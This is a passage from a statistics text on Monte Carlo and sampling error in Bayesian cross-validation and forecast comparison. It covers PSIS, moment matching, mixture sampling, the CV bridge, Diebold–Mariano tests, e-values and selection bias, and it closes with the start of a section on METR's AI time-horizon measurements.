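PSIS uses the same posterior draws for every fold, so an unlucky sample can push many fold scores in the same direction. If the errors in all 316 folds were perfectly correlated, the random error of the total would be 31.6 nats, compared with 1.8 if they were independent. Real correlations are weaker but still matter. To include them, Vehtari and Bockting calculate how much each draw changes each fold's score, then add up each draw's effects across all folds before squaring the totals.

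The R package loo adds the variances as if the folds were independent. In seven settings where PSIS was nearly always accurate enough to trust, this shortcut's estimates were 58% to 95% of the actual random error. Its 95% intervals contained the error in 81% of runs, and including the correlations raised this to 94%.

The trust rule accepts a total only if its predicted error is below 1 nat and the PSIS k-hat is at most 0.7 in every fold. The 1-nat limit is a judgement. Vehtari and Bockting note that a larger error is acceptable when the models are 20 nats apart than when they are 2 nats apart.

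Refitting gives scores that are too low on average, while PSIS gives scores that are too high because it averages inverse densities and takes minus the logarithm of the result. Scoring one model by refitting and another by PSIS therefore favours the model scored by PSIS.

### Where refitting failed

Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, had already found the problem in an example with a known answer. They drew 29 values from a standard normal distribution, added one outlier, and scored the outlier with a normal model fitted to the 29 values. With the outlier at 20, the exact log score is −44.3. The refitted score became more biased as they moved the outlier further away. The cause is the one Gustafsson and Villani describe. Too few draws fall in the part of the posterior that should contribute most to the average.

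The 2026 tests include 24 models in their ordinary form, with every parameter sampled. Refitting had a typical error below 1 nat on 18 of them. On one more, a model of the cockroach counts, the bias was small but the random error was 1.1 nats. Refitting failed badly on the remaining five, for three reasons:

- **A data model that is too narrow.** Two Poisson regressions, each with four parameters and 262 observations, had average errors of −17 and −78 nats. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so when real counts scatter more widely, some of them fall far out in its tail.
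- **Many folds.** A model with 316 groups had an error of −5 nats, or only about −0.016 per group.
- **Large groups.** Two models of pupil size in 20 people, with up to 120 measurements per person, had errors of about −48 nats.

The self-check worked well as a warning. The predicted error was above 1 nat in all 100 runs of all six cases, so the rule rejected all of those totals. It also rejected some accurate totals. In two cases with typical errors of 0.74 and 0.68 nats, 100% and 98% of runs failed the check, respectively. In the other 16 accurate cases, between 82% and 100% of runs passed.

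The predicted size of the error was less reliable. For the Poisson model whose score was 78 nats too low, the average predicted bias was −40. For one of the pupil models, it was −20, while the actual bias was −48. Vehtari and Bockting therefore advise against correcting a score by subtracting the predicted bias. Increasing the number of draws to 16,000 per fit only reduced the Poisson model's error from 78 to 69 nats.

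### Averaging over a group's own parameters

The pupil models failed because each person has their own parameters, which come from a population distribution. When a model is refit without one person's data, nothing specific to that person constrains their parameters, so the software draws them from the population distribution. The person's 120 measurements have a reasonable density only under a narrow range of parameter values, and few draws fall inside it.

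The remedy is to integrate out the person's parameters. For each draw of the shared parameters, the software averages the density over the values the person's own parameters might have, using a formula or numerical integration. The Kalman filter does the same for latent states in a time series. Integration removed the whole error in one pupil model but reduced it only from −48 to −30 in the other. Leaving out one person with 120 measurements also moved the shared parameters a long way, which integration cannot correct.

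Integrating out a group's parameters helps importance sampling even more. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, compared 11 ways of scoring whole groups and found that this integration makes importance sampling substantially more reliable. In the November tests, PSIS scores for whole groups were 7 to 340 nats too high without integration, but within 0.38 nats of the reference with it in every case but one.

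However, the self-check does not test how accurately the integral is computed. When Vehtari and Bockting used a plain Laplace approximation for the model with 316 groups, the PSIS total was 22 nats too low, yet every run passed. The approximation made almost the same error in every fold and every run, so the results looked stable. Mixture importance sampling with the same approximation had the same bias, so two methods that compute the integral the same way can agree and both be wrong. A modeller who integrates numerically can increase the number of evaluation points and check that the result stops changing.

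### Moment matching

Paananen and colleagues proposed moment matching for folds where k-hat is too high. It moves the existing draws closer to the posterior that leaves out the fold, so the model does not have to be refitted. The software first shifts all the draws by the same amount, so that their plain mean equals the importance-weighted mean of the original draws. If three draws of a parameter are 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weighted mean is 2.5, so the draws become 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The software then recalculates the weights and keeps the change only if k-hat falls. When shifting no longer helps, it tries rescaling each parameter, then adjusting the correlations between parameters.

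Moment matching takes much less time than refitting. Paananen and colleagues tested it on a cancer classifier that had 3,075 parameters and 54 measurements and took 27 minutes to fit. PSIS left about 35 folds above the k-hat limit, and refitting all of them would have taken more than 15 hours. Moment matching took 26 minutes and reduced the number of folds above the limit to about 16.

A lower k-hat does not guarantee a better score. In the 2026 tests, moment matching reduced PSIS errors from +61 to +1.3 nats and from +21 to +1.0 on the two Poisson regressions, but increased them from 3.3 to 3.9 and from 2.2 to 3.7 on two other models, probably because it computes the shift from the same draws that it then reweights.

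Vehtari and Bockting therefore use moment matching only as a check. They report the original PSIS score, and they lift a fold's warning only if fewer than 8% of folds have warnings and matching brings that fold's k-hat to 0.7 or below. The check correctly lifted warnings on accurate scores in 9 of 24 cases. In two others, most of the scores it accepted were wrong, with errors above 1 nat in 26 of 35 accepted runs in one case and 11 of 12 in the other, though no error was above 2.6 nats.

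### Mixture importance sampling

PSIS has trouble when the posterior given all the data is far from the posterior without a fold. Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, sample instead from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. The mixture's density is proportional to

p(θ | y) × Σⱼ 1/p(yⱼ | θ)

and the weight of a draw for fold i is its share of that sum:

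weight = [1/p(yᵢ | θ)] / Σⱼ [1/p(yⱼ | θ)]

Suppose a draw gives three observations densities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. The inverses are 2, 5 and 100, so the weights are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93. If the last density were 0.0001, its inverse would rise to 10,000, but the weight would still be below 1. Silva and Zanella prove that the random error of the resulting estimate has finite variance under weak conditions, which ordinary importance sampling doesn't guarantee. The method requires one extra sampling run, which took about as long as fitting the original model.

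Until 2026, users had no established way to tell whether a mixture score was accurate. In the Stan forum thread *Diagnostics for Mixture IS leave-one-out cross-validation?*, a researcher with about 3,000 binary parameters and 12,000 antibody measurements asks for one. In the new tests, the mixture's typical error was below 1 nat in 18 of 35 cases, compared with 14 for PSIS. The self-check rejected nearly all the bad runs; the main exception was a model of data from a sleep study.

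That model also shows the method's weakness. Each fold's share of the mixture is inversely proportional to its leave-one-out density. If two observations have densities of 0.1 and 0.001, the one with the lower density gets 99% of the mixture. In the sleep study, the shares of 144 observations ranged from less than one in ten million to 99.8%, so almost all the draws came from a single observation's fold.

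Vehtari and Bockting's balanced version multiplies each term in the sum by a rough PSIS estimate of that fold's density, which makes the shares about equal. For the sleep study, the shares then ranged from 0.65% to 1.45%, and the error fell from 4.4 to 0.5 nats. Balancing reduced the typical error in 27 of 36 cases and required no sampling beyond the mixture itself. Where the folds were already similar, it added random error. In one such case, the percentage of runs that could be trusted fell from 100% to 2%, but it returned to 100% with 16,000 draws.

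### The CV bridge

A modeller who refits for every fold normally ignores the draws from the original fit to all the data. The CV bridge, also new in the November paper, uses both sets. Its target is the ratio p(y)/p(y without the fold), which equals the density of the fold given the rest. If both sets contain the same number of equally informative draws, the estimate is the value λ for which

average of p/(p + λ) over the refit draws = average of λ/(p + λ) over the full-data draws

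where p is the density a draw gives to the fold. The software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until λ stops changing.

For example, suppose an observation has densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under three refit draws, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under three full-data draws. The estimate from refitting alone is the mean of the first set, 0.20. The importance sampling estimate is the harmonic mean of the second set, 0.28. The bridge estimate is 0.23. Every term in its two averages lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme draws cannot dominate the result.

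Riha and colleagues had calculated a reference score by estimating the two marginal likelihoods separately and subtracting their logarithms, as Gustafsson and Villani do for forecasts. The errors of the two estimates add up. The CV bridge estimates their ratio directly, so much of the error cancels. It needs no sampling beyond the refits and the original fit, but the draws from each refit have to overlap with those from the original fit. For the pupil models, they overlapped in only one or two of the 20 folds, and the rest failed the method's own checks.

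The Poisson regression with the largest refitting error gives the clearest comparison of the methods:

| Method | Extra sampling runs | Average error, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| PSIS | None | +61 |
| PSIS with moment matching | None | +1.3 |
| Mixture importance sampling | 1 | +118 |
| Balanced mixture | 1 | +106 |
| Refitting | 262 | −78 |
| Refitting with moment matching | 262 | −0.75 |
| CV bridge | 262 | Near 0, with a random error of 0.66 |

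The reference value is a CV bridge score averaged over 100 runs with 16,000 draws on each side, so the last row partly compares the method with itself. But moment matching brings refitting and PSIS close to the reference value from opposite sides, so a large error in that value is unlikely. Across all 24 models, raising the number of draws from 4,000 to 16,000 changed the bridge score by at most 0.31 nats.

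### Which method to try first

Vehtari and Bockting recommend starting with the cheapest method and stopping as soon as a score passes its checks:

1. Fit the model to all the data and compute PSIS.
2. If only a few folds have a k-hat above 0.7, use moment matching as a check.
3. Run the balanced mixture, and confirm that its sampler has converged.
4. If the model has group-specific parameters, integrate them out using the draws already saved. This can come before the mixture if a good integration rule is available.
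5. Refit for every fold and compute the CV bridge from the same draws.

Sometimes it is better to change the model. PSIS, mixture importance sampling and refitting all failed on the Poisson model of cockroach counts. When Vehtari and Bockting replaced the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows the variance to exceed the mean, every method came within about 1 nat of the reference. They see little reason to compute a precise score for a model when ordinary checks of its predictions have already pointed to a better one.

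Refitting is also becoming faster. Cooper and colleagues run the refits in parallel on a graphics processor, starting each from the draws of the original fit. In one example, a time series of monthly air arrivals in Australia from 1985 to 2019, fitting all 790 models one after another would have taken about 4.4 hours, but the parallel version took 6.1 seconds. These models were small autoregressions, and the method requires a sampler suited to graphics processors. The November study did not compare computing times.

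### What carries over to forecasting

LFO with a refit at every step averages densities in the same way as refitted LOO, so its random errors are independent between forecasts and its downward bias adds up over a long evaluation period. A data model that is too narrow causes the same problem, as normally distributed errors did for the US interest rate in the third quarter of 1980.

Approximate LFO reuses the same draws for every forecast between one refit and the next, so the errors in that stretch are probably correlated. In the cherry blossom study, a stretch could cover more than 100 forecasts. The direction of the bias is less clear than for PSIS with LOO, because the forward algorithm divides one average by another, and the Jensen biases from the logarithms of the two averages have opposite signs.

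The 1-nat rule has not been tested this way for forecasts. Vehtari and Bockting studied only LOO and leave-one-group-out cross-validation, with observations or groups that are independent once the parameters are known. In many time-series models, each value also depends on the preceding ones. A forecaster can still use the most practical part of the study by estimating the error of the total score instead of inspecting forecasts one by one.

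### A lead of 3 nats with an error of 2

Suppose model A scores −200 and model B scores −203, with predicted errors of 0.2 and 2 nats. B's total fails the 1-nat rule. Cooper and colleagues point out that the two models' Monte Carlo variances add when one score is subtracted from the other, so the error in A's 3-nat lead is √(0.2² + 2²), or 2.01 nats. If that error were purely random and roughly normal, B's exact score would have about a 7% chance of being higher than A's.

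The direction of the bias can change this assessment. Suppose B's error of 2 combines a bias of 1.6 with a random error of 1.2, and A's error is small enough to ignore. If B's score came from refitting, it is probably too low, and A's lead is more likely to be near 1.4 nats than 3. Vehtari and Bockting use a 95% interval that extends further on the side of the bias, here from −1.0 to 5.4 nats. If B's score came from PSIS with no k-hat warnings, it is probably too high. A's lead is then more likely to be near 4.6 nats, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.0, so A should stay ahead even though B's total fails the rule.

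In the refitting case, the modeller could take four times as many draws. If the errors shrink at the usual rates, B's predicted error falls to about 0.7 nats. If B's error hardly changes, a heavy tail is the likely cause, and the CV bridge is a better use of time than more draws.

Before doing either, the modeller should check the uncertainty that comes from having limited data, which Cooper and colleagues find is typically about ten times as large as the Monte Carlo error. If limited data gives the lead a standard error of 20 nats, eliminating the Monte Carlo error would reduce the combined standard error only from 20.1 to 20, and a lead of 3 would remain inconclusive. If limited data gives a standard error of 1 nat, the Monte Carlo error is the main source of uncertainty, and the modeller should estimate B's score more accurately before choosing A.

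## Regression simulations and inflation forecasts: when a difference counts

More posterior draws reduce Monte Carlo error but not the error from limited data, which modellers estimate from the held-out values themselves.

### The paired standard error

For models A and B, write the difference in log score at one held-out value as

dᵢ = log p_A(yᵢ) − log p_B(yᵢ)

A's lead is the sum of the n differences, and its standard error is

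SE = √n × (standard deviation of the dᵢ)

Suppose A scores 0.05 nats higher per observation on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 observations, A leads by 5 nats with a standard error of 5. With 1,600 observations, A leads by 80 nats with a standard error of 20. The lead grows in proportion to n, but the standard error grows only with √n, so their ratio rises from 1 to 4. The R package loo converts this ratio into a probability by assuming that the error is normal. Here, the probability that A is the better model rises from 84% to 99.997%.

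Stan's *loo glossary* advises comparing two models using the standard error of their paired differences instead of the standard errors of their two totals. Some observations are hard for every model to predict, so the models' scores tend to rise and fall together, and much of the variation cancels in the difference. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.875. With 100 observations, each total has a standard error of 10. Treating the totals as independent would give the difference a standard error of 14.1, but the paired standard error is 5.

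Published totals are therefore not enough to judge a lead. Over 7,324 S&P 500 returns, t-GARCH led HMNM by 19.1 nats. That lead exceeds two standard errors only if the standard deviation of the daily score differences is below about 0.11 nats. A single day with a 10-nat difference would raise the standard deviation above that threshold.

### Simulated regressions

The formula treats the differences as independent, but under cross-validation they are not, because each observation helps train the models used to score the others. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues tested how much this dependence matters for leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020; published in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2025).

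The simulations generated outcomes from a linear regression with two predictors and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The smaller model used only one predictor, and the larger model used both. The simulations varied the effect of the extra predictor and the number of observations, from 16 to 1,024, with 2,000 data sets for each setting. Because the true process was known, the real difference in ELPD could be calculated from thousands of fresh data sets and compared with the LOO estimate.

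The standard error worked well when the models clearly differed and the data were plentiful. With an effect of 0.5, leaving out the predictor lowers the expected log predictive density by about 0.11 nats per observation, or 14 nats over 128 observations. At that sample size and effect, a normal distribution described the error well, including in variants with count data, groups, curves and 10-fold cross-validation. Sivula and colleagues found no practical benefit from the Bayesian bootstrap, an alternative that randomly reweights the pointwise differences. Both approaches failed when the models made similar predictions, when the models did not account for outliers, and when there were few observations.

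### Models that predict alike

A simplified calculation shows why similar models are hard to compare. Suppose the extra predictor has no effect. The larger model still gives it an estimated coefficient that is never exactly zero. Let z be that estimate divided by its standard error, so z varies between data sets like a standard normal variable.

In a large sample with known noise variance, the smaller model's true lead is about z²/2, because the useless coefficient adds error to the larger model's forecasts. But the same coefficient also slightly improves the larger model's fit to the observed data by chance, so LOO estimates the lead at about 1 − z²/2, with a paired standard error of about |z|.

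| z | True lead of the smaller model | LOO estimate of that lead | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.50 | −3.50 | 3 |

The estimated lead falls as the true lead rises, a negative correlation that Sivula and colleagues also found in their simulations. LOO scores the larger model higher whenever z² exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of data sets, regardless of their size.

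The error in the estimated lead, 1 − z², has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the paired standard error is too small in the 84% of data sets where |z| is below 1.41. The error's skewness is −2.83, whereas a normal distribution's is 0. Sivula and colleagues prove that the skewness approaches −2.83 as the sample grows, so more data does not make the normal approximation accurate.

Choosing the wrong model here makes little difference to predictive performance. When z is 2, the larger model loses 2 nats over as many new observations as there were in the data set, which is 0.002 nats each for 1,000 observations. To judge whether the extra predictor matters, Sivula and colleagues suggest looking at the posterior for its coefficient, which may be more informative than the score.

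### Where the 4-nat rule comes from

The loo package flags any difference below 4 nats, and Stan's guidance is to treat such models as similar in predictive performance. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) traces the rule to Sivula and colleagues' work on when the standard error is likely to be too small.

McLatchie and Vehtari also offer a rough justification for the rule. If the standard error is 2, a model that leads by 4 nats has a 98% probability of being better. Weighting the models by their scores gives the leading model a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), also 98%, and a version that allows for the standard error gives it more than 90%. They call the rule ad hoc and do not propose it as a hard threshold.

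The calculation for a useless predictor gives the rule some further support, because the larger model can lead by more than 4 nats only if |z| exceeds 3.16, which happens in about 1 in 640 data sets. But the modeller still has to compare the lead with its standard error. If the standard error is 10, a lead of 4 nats gives a probability of only 66% that the leading model predicts better.

### Outliers and small samples

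To test misspecification, Sivula and colleagues shifted the mean of one observation by 20 standard deviations. This biased the LOO estimate of the difference, which exaggerated the true difference, understated it or had the wrong sign, depending on the setting. A better estimate of the standard error would not remove the bias, because it would put a narrower interval around the wrong value.

The remedy is to improve the model before comparing scores. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2025) gives an example with the reaction times of 18 people whose sleep was restricted to three hours a night. One model gives each person their own average reaction time, and a larger one also lets the effect of each further day of short sleep vary between people. With normal errors, the larger model scores 14 nats higher, with a standard error of 9.7. A few outliers inflate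 the estimated noise, which makes the forecasts too wide for everyone else.

After Vehtari and Bockting replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, the lead rose to 45 nats and its standard error fell to 8.6. The ratio of the lead to its standard error rose from 1.4 to 5.2 with the same 144 observations. The larger model with Student's t errors also beat the same model with normal errors by 41 nats, with a standard error of 13.

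With fewer than about 100 observations, the standard error is unreliable even for well-specified models and is usually too small. Stan's rough remedy is to double it. Vehtari and Bockting apply this to 17 primate species, predicting the energy content of milk from body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex. The table shows how much lower three simpler models score than the model with both predictors.

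| Model | Nats behind | Standard error | Probability of being worse | Same, with the standard error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass only | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| No predictors | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex only | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Doubling does not correct the skewness, and Vehtari and Bockting conclude that the four models have no practical difference in predictive performance. Yet in the model with both predictors, the 95% intervals for both coefficients exclude zero. The data inform the coefficients even though 17 noisy outcomes are not enough to distinguish the models' forecasts.

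Many economic comparisons also have few forecasts to score. The GDP forecasts scored earlier cover 56 quarters, and the Lake Huron series has 78 one-step forecasts.

### Differences that are correlated over time

Sivula and colleagues leave the effect of dependence in time series to future research. If one model forecasts turbulent periods better than another, its advantage may persist for months, producing runs of similar score differences. Such differences contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

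Suppose the differences follow a first-order autoregression, AR(1), so that their correlation is ρ at a distance of one period, ρ² at two, and so on. In a long series, the variance of their sum is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the standard error is multiplied by √3, or about 1.73. In the example with 1,600 observations, it rises from 20 to 34.6 nats, and the 80-nat lead falls from 4 standard errors to 2.3. The 1,600 differences give the same precision as about 533 independent ones.

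Overlapping forecasts make the score differences dependent even when the models' relative quality does not change. A forecast of growth over the next four quarters shares three of those quarters with the forecast made one quarter later. If the score differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at distances of one, two and three quarters, the variance of their mean is four times as large as it would be if they were independent, so 56 differences are worth about 14 independent ones.

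### The Diebold–Mariano and Amisano–Giacomini tests

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano built this adjustment into a test in 1995. Their null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have the same expected score. The test divides the mean difference by a standard error that allows for dependence:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_m)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and m is the number of lags the analyst includes. For forecasts h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano used h − 1 lags because the errors of good forecasts share shocks only over that span. Differences can remain correlated for longer, so many analysts include more lags and give the distant ones less weight.

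If the null hypothesis is true and the series is long, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the 1,600 correlated differences, V is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which gives DM = 2.31 and a p-value of 0.02. The test works with squared errors, the CRPS (the distance-sensitive score used for epidemic forecasts) or log scores.

Gianni Amisano, co-author of the S&P 500 studies, and Raffaella Giacomini published a version for log scores in 2007. They multiply each difference by a weight that depends on the outcome:

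weighted difference = w(yₜ) × [log p_A(yₜ) − log p_B(yₜ)]

With w = 1 for every outcome, this is a Diebold–Mariano test on log scores. A central bank worried about deflation could instead give more weight to low inflation. The test still divides the mean weighted difference by a standard error that allows for dependence.

However, unequal weights make the score improper. Suppose inflation has a 10% chance of being low, 80% of being normal and 10% of being high, and only low and high outcomes count. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.2 × log 0.1, or −0.46. A forecast of 50% low and 50% high gets 0.2 × log 0.5, or −0.14. The weighted test can therefore favour a model just because it exaggerates the tails. Later researchers fixed this by also scoring the total probability that a forecast puts outside the region of interest.

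Amisano and Giacomini fit the models to windows of limited length, so their test compares forecasting methods, including the errors from estimating parameters on limited data. An expanding window causes a problem when one model is the other plus some useless terms. The two forecasts converge as the data accumulate, and the standard normal distribution no longer reliably approximates the distribution of the test statistic. Sivula and colleagues found the same difficulty when comparing similar regression models.

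### Checking a test repeatedly

These tests also assume that the analyst fixed the length of the evaluation in advance. Forecasters more often look at the scores every month and act when something seems wrong. An analyst who applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a test that remains valid however often the analyst checks it. They forecast annual consumer price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The US evaluation has 470 monthly forecasts from 1986 to 2025, and the euro-area one has 175 from 2010. They compared nine models:

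- A Gaussian no-change forecast, centred on the latest inflation rate.
- A rolling mean of recent inflation.
- A probabilistic no-change forecast, which uses a set of recent inflation rates as its distribution.
- An ARIMA model, which predicts the next change in inflation from the last one.
- Three Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs) with different priors.
- A dynamic factor model, which condenses about 20 economic series into a few common factors.
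- A distributional random forest, which builds its forecast from past months that resemble the present.

Grob and colleagues measured accuracy with the CRPS and did not report log scores. Their sequential test is a test of calibration based on the probability integral transform (PIT), whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if a model is calibrated.

The test measures evidence against the model with an e-value, a running product that starts at 1. Before each outcome, the software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the earlier PIT values. After the outcome, it multiplies the e-value by the height of that curve at the new PIT value. If the model is calibrated, the multiplier averages 1, so the e-value does not grow on average.

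If a model's forecasts are too wide, its PIT values cluster around 0.5. A bet on the curve 6z(1 − z) multiplies the capital by 1.5 each time a value of 0.5 occurs, so 12 such values in a row turn a starting capital of 1 into 130. The capital is the e-value, and if the model is calibrated, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. An analyst can therefore check it every month and reject calibration the first time it reaches 100.

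Outcomes overlap at longer horizons, so Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into h interleaved series, bet on each separately and average the results. The formal test then requires a higher threshold, about 300 at three months and 675 at twelve.

### What the inflation study established

The table shows the one-month results, with one VAR standing for all three. A lower CRPS is better.

| Model | CRPS, US | Peak e-value, US | CRPS, euro area | Peak e-value, euro area |
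|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.191 | 18,200 | 0.170 | 200 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.193 | 97,000 | 0.170 | About 10⁷ |
| Gaussian no-change | 0.206 | 1,870 | 0.182 | 1,210 |
| VAR, Minnesota prior | 0.250 | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.219 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Random forest | 0.296 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.508 | About 100 |
| Probabilistic no-change | 0.740 | 57 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Rolling mean | 0.792 | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | 1.038 | 3.4 × 10⁷ |

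Grob and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian no-change forecast and the ARIMA model were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons. That conclusion is too favourable for one-month forecasts, where the e-values for both models exceeded the threshold of 100 in both economies. It is better supported for the ARIMA model's longer US forecasts, where the e-value peaked at 78, 32 and 6 at three, six and twelve months, but the test also loses power at longer horizons.

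The evidence against the VARs is much stronger. Their forecasts were too narrow, and the e-values jumped during the financial crisis of 2008–09 in the United States and the inflation surge of 2021–22 in the euro area. But a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares all the PIT values at once with an even spread, did not reject any of the VARs at one month in either economy. Full-sample tests can miss a fault that is brief or changes direction. For example, the US factor model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, so its PIT values look nearly even over the whole period.

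Grob and colleagues tested each model's calibration but did not test whether the differences between models were significant. A calibration test cannot substitute for a test of those differences. At one month in the United States, the probabilistic no-change forecast was the only model to stay below 100 in the calibration test, yet its CRPS was nearly four times that of the ARIMA model.

Some gaps are still more credible than others. At one month, the ARIMA model's CRPS was 17% to 24% lower than that of the VAR with the Normal–Wishart prior in all three economies, although these economies share many shocks, so the three results are not independent. The gap of 0.002 between the ARIMA and factor models in the United States is too small to matter. At twelve months, the random forest's CRPS in the United States was 0.620, 38% lower than the ARIMA model's 1.005, but the evaluation covers only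 about 39 separate years.

### E-values and log scores

E-values are closely related to log scores. Multiplying a forecast density by the fitted beta curve gives a recalibrated forecast. For one-month forecasts, the log of the e-value is the recalibrated forecast's log score minus the original's, in nats. The threshold of 100 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 nats, and the US ARIMA model's highest e-value corresponds to 9.8 nats.

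The same reasoning applies to any rival forecast made before the outcome. If model B's distribution is exactly right, the ratio of A's density to B's averages 1, so the chance that A ever leads by 4.6 nats is at most 1%. t-GARCH's lead of 19.1 nats is therefore overwhelming evidence that HMNM is not exactly right. Few people would have believed that it was, though, and the lead does not show that t-GARCH is better on average.

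Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the more useful hypothesis that one forecaster does not outperform another on average. They calculate a confidence sequence, an interval for the average score difference so far that is updated after every outcome. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every point in time, so an analyst can stop as soon as it excludes zero. They apply the method to real baseball and weather forecasts.

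The extra freedom requires wider intervals than a single test at a fixed date. A guarantee like this also needs some limit on how extreme a single difference can be, and differences in log scores can be arbitrarily large. Organisers of a forecasting contest could set such a limit by requiring forecasters to give every bin a minimum probability.

### Picking the best of many models

Comparing many models creates a different kind of false alarm. Even if none is better than a baseline, some will score higher by luck, and the analyst will pick the one with the highest score. McLatchie and Vehtari define selection-induced bias as the chosen model's estimated score minus its true ELPD.

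Their method starts by asking how large the best lead would be if all K candidates were as good as the baseline. They treat the estimated leads as independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The expected highest lead is then about

σ × Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a standard normal value. They estimate σ from the spread of the candidates above the median, because the upper tail determines the maximum. With σ = 2 nats, the expected highest lead is 1.3 nats for 2 models, 3.3 for 10, 5.2 for 100 and 6.6 for 1,000. With 100 models, a lead above 4 nats is therefore what chance alone would produce.

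McLatchie and Vehtari tested this on regressions with 100 observations, in which at most one candidate predictor had a real effect. When none did, the best lead, averaged over 100 simulations, closely matched the formula. With 100 candidates, the bias remained a concern until the real predictor's effect exceeded about 0.3. Selection inflated the chosen model's reported score, but its true performance was barely worse than the best available.

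The harm can build up when an analyst makes many choices in a row. In forward search, the analyst adds the predictor that raises the LOO score most, then repeats the search with the remaining predictors. Each step can add a small gain due to chance, so the score may keep rising after the model has stopped improving.

McLatchie and Vehtari correct the gain at each step separately. If the best gain is below the expected highest lead, they subtract 1.5 times that lead from the gain. Otherwise, they leave the gain unchanged. For an expected highest lead of 4 nats, a gain of 3 becomes 3 − 6 = −3, while a gain of 5 stays at 5. They stop the search where the total of the corrected gains is highest.

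The correction subtracts more than the lucky gain because estimated and true differences are negatively correlated. In the calculation for a useless predictor, an estimated gain of 1 nat accompanied a true loss of 2. A multiplier of 1 would suit estimates unrelated to the truth, and 2 would suit a perfect negative correlation. McLatchie and Vehtari chose 1.5 because an earlier study had found a correlation of about −0.8 in a single example, and they acknowledge that this may not hold generally. The sharp cutoff is another weakness, since with an expected lead of 4, a gain of 3.9 becomes −2.1 but a gain of 4.1 is unchanged.

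The correction was still useful for deciding when to stop adding predictors. In simulations with 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered, it removed too little bias when there were only 100 observations, but it showed where extra predictors stopped helping. On four real data sets, the models selected with it predicted better than those with the highest uncorrected scores, though it overcorrected on one data set, of sonar readings.

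The calculation uses only scores the analyst already has, so it takes seconds or minutes. It is less reliable when the candidates make similar predictions, because their leads are then not independent. With ten or more candidates, McLatchie and Vehtari use Pareto k-hat to check whether the tail of the leads is too heavy for the normal assumption.

If the largest lead is no higher than chance would produce, they recommend averaging or stacking the models instead of choosing one, provided the models are not nested. When the k-hat check fails, they suggest nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside every fold and scores the winner on data not used to choose it. A forecaster with a long series can do something similar with less computation by choosing the model on the earlier years and scoring it once on the later ones.

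## AI time horizons: four growth curves with nearly equal scores

Two models can also get similar scores because the held-out data barely test the feature they differ on. A reanalysis of data on AI progress, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, compared four growth curves by leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO). Their scores were within about 6 nats of each other, but three curves reach a distant milestone on dates up to two and a half years apart, and the fourth almost never reaches it.

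### Measuring AI systems in human time

The data come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with 50% probability. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may take more or less time.

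As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe, version 1.1 of the test has 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR pays engineers to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value. Each AI system attempts a task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

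P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the system has a 70% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 30% for an eight-hour task.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to log h against release date, so the fitted horizon grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves.

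### Four shapes for one set of results

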